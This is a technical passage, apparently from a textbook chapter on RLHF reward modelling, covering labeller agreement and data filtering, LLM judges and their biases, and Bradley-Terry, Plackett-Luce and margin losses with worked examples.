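Preferences weren't clearly more consistent from one labeller to the next. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

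$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one labeller answers $i$ and another answers $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if their answers were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Squaring the difference makes large disagreements count much more than small ones.

For helpfulness ratings, kappa was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, removed unreliable labellers and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response, and to 0.791 after they removed responses on which labellers still differed widely. For preferences, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after similar filtering. The final figures are hard to compare because the scales and filters differ.

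The filtering also raises agreement automatically, whether or not the labels become more accurate. Suppose five labellers give −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The average is −0.2, close to a tie. Filtering keeps the three most similar scores, 1, 1 and 2, and drops the two that favoured the first response, so the remaining labels all favour the second.

A better test of the labels is how well a reward model trained on them performs. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

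| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences did about equally well, as long as training used the strength of each preference. Using both was slightly better, and the fourth row suggests that the preferences added information the ratings lacked. But the researchers also used RewardBench to choose training settings and saved versions of each model, so differences of less than a point may not mean much.

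Separately collected preferences had a clearer advantage over pairs made from the ratings when used to train a language model directly. The model trained on them scored 40.4 on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6 for the other model.

Ratings remain useful when a developer needs an absolute standard. A reward model trained on the 0–4 helpfulness scale gives scores that mostly stay within that range, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best model trained on preferences gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

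Clear definitions can make ratings more consistent. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for evaluation, and described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant for each quality. A summary with any claim that was not in the post, however small, could score no higher than 5 for accuracy.

The evidence therefore supports having the same person judge the responses side by side, on a form that records how much better one is. It isn't strong enough to conclude that people should rank responses rather than rate them.

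### How often labellers agree

Labellers disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues' labellers 72%. Stiennon and colleagues were no more consistent themselves. On a set of summaries from one supervised model, they agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), and labellers agreed with them 77% of the time.

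Disagreement on a quarter of comparisons doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

This gives $p = 0.83$, so about 17% of labels would be wrong. The majority of three labellers would be right 92% of the time and agree with another person 78% of the time. In practice, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

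Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could label more comparisons. In the example, labeling three different pairs once each gives about 2.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones, while labeling one pair three times gives one answer that is right 92% of the time. Because responses are easy to generate, labeling more pairs is often better for training, although it leaves more errors in the data. Repeated labels are more useful for a test set, where each error distorts the measurement.

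*HelpSteer2* used more than one labeller per response, while its predecessor, HelpSteer, used only one. A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on *HelpSteer2*. However, stronger and more varied models wrote the responses in the new dataset, so the extra labellers don't account for all of the improvement. They were also expensive. About 1,000 people worked on the project, and Wang and colleagues and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

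### Removing disagreement from the data

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding doubtful labels, a way to remove labellers' mistakes, generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but more useful than no label. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested filtering by agreement on the same data. Some pairs of summaries had many votes. For one pair, all 22 voters chose the same summary, and for another, the vote split 11 to 11. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same range of agreement as the full data, and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

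The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate. Summaries that everyone ranks the same way tend to be far apart in quality, so a reward model learns little from comparing them.

Filtering also changed which qualities the reward model captured. Gooding and Mansoor compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that reaches 1 when the two orders match. The high-agreement model had a correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance, compared with 0.35 and 0.74 for the model trained on a range of agreement. Selecting for agreement may therefore make a reward model more sensitive to factual errors but less sensitive to whether a summary includes what matters.

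In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, mild filtering did help. Keeping the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3%. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because a pair that one person finds difficult can still have a right answer, whereas when annotators call opposite responses "much better", one of them has probably misunderstood something.

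### Mistakes or different values

The calculation above assumed that people who disagree with the majority are mistaken. The figures would be the same if nobody made a mistake and, on every pair, 17% of people preferred the other response. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two cases. Gooding and Mansoor describe earlier research that separates random variation from systematic disagreement, and cite the linguist Ovesdotter Alm, who argued in 2011 that looking for a single true answer to subjective questions is impractical and unnecessary.

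One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples shows how reasonable labellers can disagree about two summaries without misreading anything. A woman whose mother had left her wrote a post about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary said she was having doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridesmaids, which covered more of the post but overstated what she wrote. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but missed the rest. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

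Some evidence suggests that people disagree about comparisons because they make mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. People who had missed an error would change their minds once a colleague pointed it out. But agreement could also have risen because colleagues persuaded or deferred to one another, and they were all working toward the same definition of a good summary.

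Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The gap would be much larger if the groups had very different preferences. However, the labellers had passed a test that partly measured how often their rankings matched the researchers', so people with unusual preferences were less likely to be included. A separate group who hadn't taken the test agreed with each other more often than these labellers did, 77.3% of the time, but they came from the same contracting companies.

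Most of the disagreement in the InstructGPT data probably comes from differences in taste, such as whether a reader wants a brief answer or a thorough one, which can come up with almost any prompt. Only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinions and 1.1% for moral judgements, too few for moral or political differences to explain most of the disagreement.

Labellers may disagree because some make mistakes or because they want different things, and the remedies differ. More labels per pair, better instructions and discussion reduce mistakes. If people want different things, these measures only determine more precisely what the majority wants, and removing outliers removes the minority's views. To help distinguish the two causes, a developer could give labellers some pairs twice. A labeller who reverses their choice was probably unsure or careless, while one who repeats an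 unusual choice probably means it. The developer could then keep each labeller's identity in the data and check whether the same people regularly disagree with the majority.

### Language models as labellers

Like a human labeller, an LLM judge gets instructions, the prompt and the responses. As with generative reward models, its verdict can come from a written judgement or from token probabilities, and it can compare responses or rate each one separately. For the 64,000 prompts in *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 rated each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Researchers later averaged each response's four ratings to make pairs, with the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random other response as rejected.

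The order of the responses can affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that put this bias at between 25% and 75% for judges based on GPT-4 and Claude. Wang's human labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which could help explain the gap. The 2023 figures are weak evidence about current judges, but swapping the responses is an easy way to check any judge for this bias.

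Suppose a judge always picks the first response in 30% of pairs, regardless of content, and judges the rest correctly. If one model's responses always come first, that model gains an unfair advantage. Randomising the order removes the advantage, but about half of the verdicts on those pairs, or 15% of all labels, will still be wrong. Running the judge in both orders takes twice as much computation, but it reveals the affected pairs because their two verdicts contradict each other. The developer can then discard these pairs or send them to a person.

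Swapping can also be part of a judge's training, as it was for ToolRM. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a comparison and then name the better response. Adding swapped copies of the training pairs raised its RewardBench score from 86.8% to 88.1%.

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour responses written by itself or by closely related models. It is harder to detect than order bias because a strong model's responses may actually be better. To tell the difference, the developer needs human labels for the same pairs. If a judge picks its own responses 70% of the time and people pick them 55% of the time, quality doesn't explain the gap. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. Combining judges from several families also helps, unless they share the same biases.

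A reward model can pick up the preferences of the judge that labelled its training data. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. On three sets of difficult test pairs labelled by people, the two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On three sets labelled by GPT-4, the Skywork model was 10.8 to 19.2 points ahead. It had probably learned to predict GPT-4's choices in particular, so testing it on GPT-4's labels would overstate how well it predicts human choices.

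How well judges agree with people depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that on PPE Preference, a test based on real human preferences, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with people 67.7% and 67.3% of the time. These scores are not far below the rate at which people agree with each other, which is about 72% in the datasets above. In the earlier calculation, even a judge that always found the right answer would match an individual labeller only 83% of the time.

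Better reasoning makes a bigger difference when there is a correct answer. JudgeBench tests judges on difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose the better response 59.8% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did so 86.2% of the time at its highest reasoning effort. A developer choosing a judge should test current models, ideally on their own prompts.

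Judges are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. The policy may have changed by the time the human labels arrive, while a judge can label new responses the same day.

Correcting for a model judge's bias uses up some of the savings over human labels. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 for each verdict, at made-up prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Each verdict then costs 0.35 cents. Collecting five verdicts in each order from each of three judges takes 30 verdicts and costs 10.5 cents, slightly more than the lowest estimate for human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Using model judges can also raise legal problems. Wang and colleagues paid people to label *HelpSteer2*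 partly because many providers' terms forbid using their models' output to develop competing models.

### Combining people and language models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a small amount of careful human work to guide many automatic labels. Its dataset, SynPref-40M, contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The pairs already had labels of uneven quality, and the main task was to decide which to keep, reverse or discard.

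The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model first described each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and how to judge that pair. Human labellers then checked a subset. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. These human-checked pairs were the "gold" data. LLM judges labelled a larger "silver" set for training the reward model.

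Each round concentrated on the reward model's weaknesses. The researchers tested it on the gold pairs and, for each one, looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. The number they retrieved depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the model got a pair wrong, the researchers retrieved eight similar ones. If it was right with a probability of 0.7, they retrieved three, and with 0.9, just one. The judges then labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their instructions. The researchers randomised the order of the responses, sampled several verdicts from each judge and combined the results across different models. They used comparisons because people and language models would have struggled to apply the same rating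 scale.

The second stage used no new human labels. A pair stayed in if the reward model gave the existing choice a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, the judges decided. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept a pair if this model's preference and that of either the judges or the first reward model matched its label. About 5 million pairs passed this filter. These checks save a great deal of computation, but they can't catch an error that the reward models share. For example, if both favour confident-sounding answers, a pair that wrongly rewards confidence will pass.

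The project produced 26 million curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. Reversing labels helps only if most of them were wrong, so the filters seem to have been good at finding mislabeled pairs.

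The researchers tested the labelling methods separately in the first round. Filtering the data with LLM judges alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points over the starting set, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to their result, which was still below that of careful human filtering.

However, people weren't much better without help. In another experiment, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 points:

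| Human labelling method | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With the language model's description of the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full procedure, including search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from telling people what to look for and giving them the means to check it. The most successful human labellers also used language models as assistants, so the comparison isn't strictly between people and language models. A language model judge with search and code execution might narrow the gap, but the experiment didn't include one.

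According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and its 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent human datasets released for training models. Teams new to the method often skip human labelling and use LLM judges or existing reward models.

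## How rankings are turned into a scalar reward

Training a reward model on preference pairs uses two formulas. One turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a labeller prefers the first. The other turns that probability into the loss that training minimizes.

### From two scores to a loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual probability formula in 1952. In their model, every item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

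$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A wins 75% of the time. A network's score can be negative, so reward models use $p = e^r$, which is positive for any score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then leaves only the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

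A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

The same formula also follows if we assume that labellers make random errors. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), Rho and Lee model a labeller's impression of each response as its reward plus a random error, and the labeller picks the response that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a particular lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case, in which the difference in perceived quality follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference between two fixed scores. Both derivations assume that errors have the same typical size for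 every pair, whether the labeller is comparing two jokes or two long legal analyses.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the weights that make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible. That joint probability is a product over pairs, and taking its negative logarithm turns it into a sum of losses, one for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

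The loss is 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.127 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.127 when it is behind by 2. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability would be a different objective. A model that gives two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one that gives both 0.5. But the product of the probabilities is 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the logarithmic loss is lower for the second, which isn't confidently wrong about either choice.

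### No text has a score beforehand

In the published recipes for standard reward models, pairs of responses go directly into the loss, labeled only with which response won. The network learns from these pairs to give each response a number. Developers don't first calculate a number for each response, such as an Elo rating, and then train the network to reproduce it.

Some methods do fit scores first, for other purposes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, compares attempts at the same task that had the same outcome. It fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt and then converts the scores to rewards. It penalizes large scores because an attempt that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite one. For larger groups, it pairs attempts in rounds, as in a chess tournament, so eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of the 28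 needed to compare every pair. The scores apply only to those attempts, so a new attempt would need new comparisons, whereas a trained reward model can score any text.

### One ranking, six losses

For the career question from the beginning, the labeller ranked the four responses A, B, C, D. Partway through training, the reward model might score them 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6.

| Pair (better response first) | Gap | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
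|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| A, C | 0.2 | 55% | 0.598 |
| A, D | 1.6 | 83% | 0.184 |
| B, C | −0.3 | 43% | 0.854 |
| B, D | 1.1 | 75% | 0.287 |
| C, D | 1.4 | 80% | 0.220 |

The average loss is 0.436. The model ranks B and C in the wrong order, and that pair contributes a third of the total loss.

Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome. For B and C, that probability is 0.574. B's pair with D also pushes it up by 0.250, and its pair with A pushes it down by 0.378, for a total of 0.447 upward. The totals for the other responses are 0.996 upward for A, 0.827 downward for C and 0.616 downward for D. If the scores could move freely, a step of twice the average push would bring A, B, C and D to 1.33, 0.65, 0.52 and −0.81, which matches the labeller's order.

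The optimiser changes the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so raising B's score also raises the scores of other responses with similar vectors. This is how a reward model learns to score text that no labeller has seen.

The loss stays above zero even when the scores are in the right order. Doubling all four of the new scores would lower it further, and so would doubling them again, so a single consistent ranking puts no limit on the gaps between scores. Disagreement in the data does limit them. If 73% of labellers prefer one kind of response to another, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 1. A larger gap raises the loss on the dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the rest.

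### Why the pairs of one prompt stay together

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling puts those pairs in different batches, so the model trains on the same text eight separate times. This has much the same effect as going through the data more than once, which tends to make reward models overfit.

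The researchers instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and averaged their losses:

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The network now scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs, which takes nine forward passes instead of the 72 needed to score both responses in every pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting stopped and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. If a labeller badly misplaced one response, the resulting wrong pairs also affect only one update.

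Without dividing by the number of pairs, a prompt with nine responses would have six times the influence of a prompt with four, only because it has 36 pairs instead of six.

Meta used a related shortcut for the reward model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its labellers sometimes edited the response they had chosen, so the edited version ranked first, the chosen response second and the rejected one third. The developers put the prompt and all its responses into one text, with the responses in random order. They describe this as an approximation to scoring each response separately, and it made training more efficient without lowering accuracy.

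Most developers go through preference data only once, according to Lambert. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that longer training led to overfitting. Each pair has one label and many labels are wrong, so a large network can lower its training loss by memorizing the wrong labels and predicting them confidently. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates more passes. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 passes over their example responses. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but the responses kept improving according to both human ratings and reward model scores.

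### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss ignores how much better the chosen response was. Meta's labellers for Llama 2 marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, and the developers subtracted a margin $m$ that grew with this rating:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In the example above, A already scores 1.6 higher than D, which gives the pair a loss of 0.184. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.437 and the push on each score from 0.168 to 0.354, so training keeps widening the gap. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs that were easy to tell apart, where it was already most accurate. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final model correctly ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones.

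Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. A plausible reason is that a large dataset already reflects how strongly labellers prefer one response to another. When two responses seem similar in quality, labellers disagree about which is better, and training on their conflicting labels keeps the gap between the two rewards small.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) finds that the benefit depends on the data. Adding a margin to the whole dataset helped. On the strongest preferences alone, a margin brought only minor gains, and the reward model overfitted those pairs quickly. Soft labels worked better there, especially together with a margin. A soft label replaces certainty about the winner with a probability such as 0.9:

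$$L = -0.9 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. This loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises beyond it, so training does not push the scores further apart than that.

Rating the strength of a preference takes labellers extra effort, but data that a project already has may contain signs of strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a labeller takes to choose, since people tend to choose faster when the preference is strong. Some labellers are faster than others, so the method compares times only within one labeller's work. It sorts that person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps in reward. On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry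 model. Real response times also depend on text length and interruptions, which the simulation only partly reproduces.

### A loss for the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

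With the original scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.6, the three factors are 0.381, 0.373 and 0.802. The labeller's ranking therefore has a probability of 11.4%, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 2.17. The ranking with B and C swapped has a higher probability, 14.4%, because the reward model mistakenly scores C above B. For two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert names Starling, a pair of early open models, as an example of the formula's use.

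Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of four responses as three successive choices, which is closer to what the labeller did than six separate comparisons. But it assumes that adding another option never changes the odds between the existing ones. Suppose labellers are evenly split between A and B, and someone adds an exact copy of A. The model now predicts that B will come first a third of the time, though half the labellers still prefer it. Responses sampled from one policy are often near-copies of each other. Rho and Lee, whose own model makes the same assumption, consider it tolerable when all the responses answer the same prompt.

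### A free constant for every prompt

Adding the same number to every reward changes no ranking, as noted earlier, and the number can even differ from prompt to prompt. The developer could add 10 to the scores for the career question and subtract 5 from the scores for a question about tax, and the total loss would still be the same. For any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

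The loss therefore doesn't determine what a score of 0 means, or whether a response that scores 2 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 1 on another.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores is harmless if the scores are compared only with each other. The best of 16 responses stays the best, and reinforcement learning algorithms that subtract the average reward for each prompt remove the constant. It becomes a problem when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps those above some score, or wants to know if even the best response is good enough to show to a user.

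Ouyang and colleagues add the same constant to the reward for every prompt, so that their labellers' own responses average 0. This gives a reward of 0 a clear meaning but can't correct for differences between prompts.

Rho and Lee change the data instead. Their labellers can reject all the responses, and the model treats rejection as an extra option with a reward fixed at 0. The chance of choosing response $i$ is:

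$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 stands for the option to reject everything, because $e^0 = 1$. If one pair of responses has rewards of 1 and 0 and another has rewards of −1 and −2, a Bradley-Terry model gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred in both. With the extra option, labellers would reject both responses 21% of the time in the first pair and 67% of the time in the second. A positive reward now means that a typical labeller would accept the response.

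The developer should not rebalance the data after labelling. If labellers reject every response in 20% of cases and the developer resamples the data to raise that share to 50%, every reward drops by 1.39, and many acceptable responses appear unacceptable.

Rho and Lee used the signal to stop sampling early. The policy writes a few responses at a time, and the program stops as soon as one passes the threshold. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a strict setting accepted 70% fewer inadequate responses than ordinary best-of-N sampling, and a lenient one was over 22% faster. The task is narrow, and the method needs labels that most existing datasets don't have. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did let labellers choose "neither is valid", but excluded those cases from training. The standard that zero represents also depends on the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they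 would reject in a factual answer. A story and a factual answer that both get a reward of 1 are therefore not necessarily equal in quality.

### Selecting responses across prompts

Although the loss leaves the constant free, a trained network doesn't set it at random, because the same weights score every prompt and were initialized from a language model that already distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The Llama 2 researchers had three people rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores matched the ratings well overall, even though the models were trained on pairwise comparisons.

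*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how useful reward model scores are for choosing among responses to different prompts. Its main test pools four responses to each of 378 prompts, with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the result is the average human rating of the 30% it scores highest. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 3.20 and 3.33.

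Subtracting each prompt's average score, an obvious way to make prompts comparable, lowered the rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The researchers calculated the average from 12 further responses to every prompt and subtracted it from the scores of the four candidates. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it removes real differences between prompts, because some have better candidates than others. If all four responses to an easy question are good and all four to a hard one are poor, subtracting the average gives the best poor response the same score as the best good one. Selecting by the adjusted scores took more responses from the prompts with the worst candidates. The adjustment also reduced quality for all six models on a test of following instructions, and for five of the six on news summaries.

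Training on ratings can determine the constant that training on pairs leaves undetermined. For one prompt, the squared error between rewards and ratings splits into an error in the gaps between responses and an error in their average. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 3 and 1, the gap is correct but the average is 1 too low, which a pairwise loss would not correct. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the right averages, with averages swapped between prompts, and with no target for the average. In their models with 1.7 billion parameters, training with the right averages raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points compared with no target and by 0.111 points compared with swapped averages.

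The model trained without averages ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but it chose worse responses from the pool. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on pairs may therefore pick the wrong one for filtering data. In a separate experiment on preference pairs from *HelpSteer2*, the model trained with the right averages beat a Bradley-Terry model by 0.180 points.

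Even with the better scores, a fixed cut-off is unreliable across datasets. For five of the six open models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the main dataset kept 46–60% of those in *HelpSteer2*. It is also unclear how much the policy benefits from better selection. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on responses selected with and without the subtraction.

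### Is one scale enough?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a place on one scale and that all labellers share that scale, apart from random error. This is a stronger assumption than that preferences aren't circular. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores can fit the preferences exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each pair then has a score gap of 1, so A should beat C by a gap of 2, or 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though no labeller's preferences need be circular. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B about 61% of the time, B beats C about 61% and A beats C about 72%.

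A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each response in a pair, even though the labellers split two to one. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Lambert cites the theorem in *Lecture 8* among the limits of the approach.

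A split population causes problems even when preferences aren't circular. If 60% of users strongly prefer brief answers and 40% strongly prefer thorough ones, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.4 in favour of brevity. The gap would be the same if every user were nearly indifferent. A policy trained on this reward learns to give all users brief answers.

Lambert objects more broadly that the theory behind using a single number doesn't apply to people's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms. Labellers break these axioms because their preferences shift during the work, depend on how the question is put, and cover several qualities at once. Lambert also cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that a choice isn't the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who observed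 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone picks a flattering answer but wishes they didn't like flattery.

A good statistical fit can't rule this out. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a consistent habit, such as preferring a familiar format, fits perfectly on a single scale. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but a tired labeller takes in only half of the difference and habitually adds 0.8 for B's format. The labeller then prefers B by 0.3. Without further assumptions, no reward model design can separate the labeller's considered judgement from habit or inattention using comparisons alone.

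The main reply is that the Bradley-Terry model is useful in practice. Lambert himself calls it an approximation that often works well, and its predictions can be tested. For the small, carefully selected group of labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' project, a single scale predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller did. This is only weak evidence about users whose preferences differ from those of the labellers.

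Developers can also score responses on more than one scale. Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, and each model outperformed the other on its own test set. It used one score at a time instead of a weighted sum. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A high helpfulness score therefore couldn't offset a safety score below 0.15.

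*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that pairwise comparisons and separate ratings support each other. A model that predicts the ratings closely must also predict the comparisons well. For example, if every score is within 0.2 of the right value, the gap between two scores is off by at most 0.4, and the predicted probability that one response is preferred is off by at most 0.1. This addresses the concern about lost detail, but someone still has to decide how to trade one quality for another, and for whom.

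### Weighting data from mixed sources

Most large preference datasets combine judgments from several groups of labellers, so the scale a reward model learns depends on the mixture. Llama 2 set the proportions by experiment. It combined 1.4 million of its own comparisons with 1.5 million from public datasets. Its safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

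Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a separate weight $w_i$ for each pair instead:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen},i} - r_{\text{rejected},i})$$

A weight of 2 has the same effect on this sum as including the pair twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. The weights are chosen using a small, trusted target set. All weights start at 1. After some training, the program computes, for each pair, how the loss on the target set would have changed if that pair had counted slightly more. It raises the weights of pairs that would have reduced this loss, lowers the others, and continues training.

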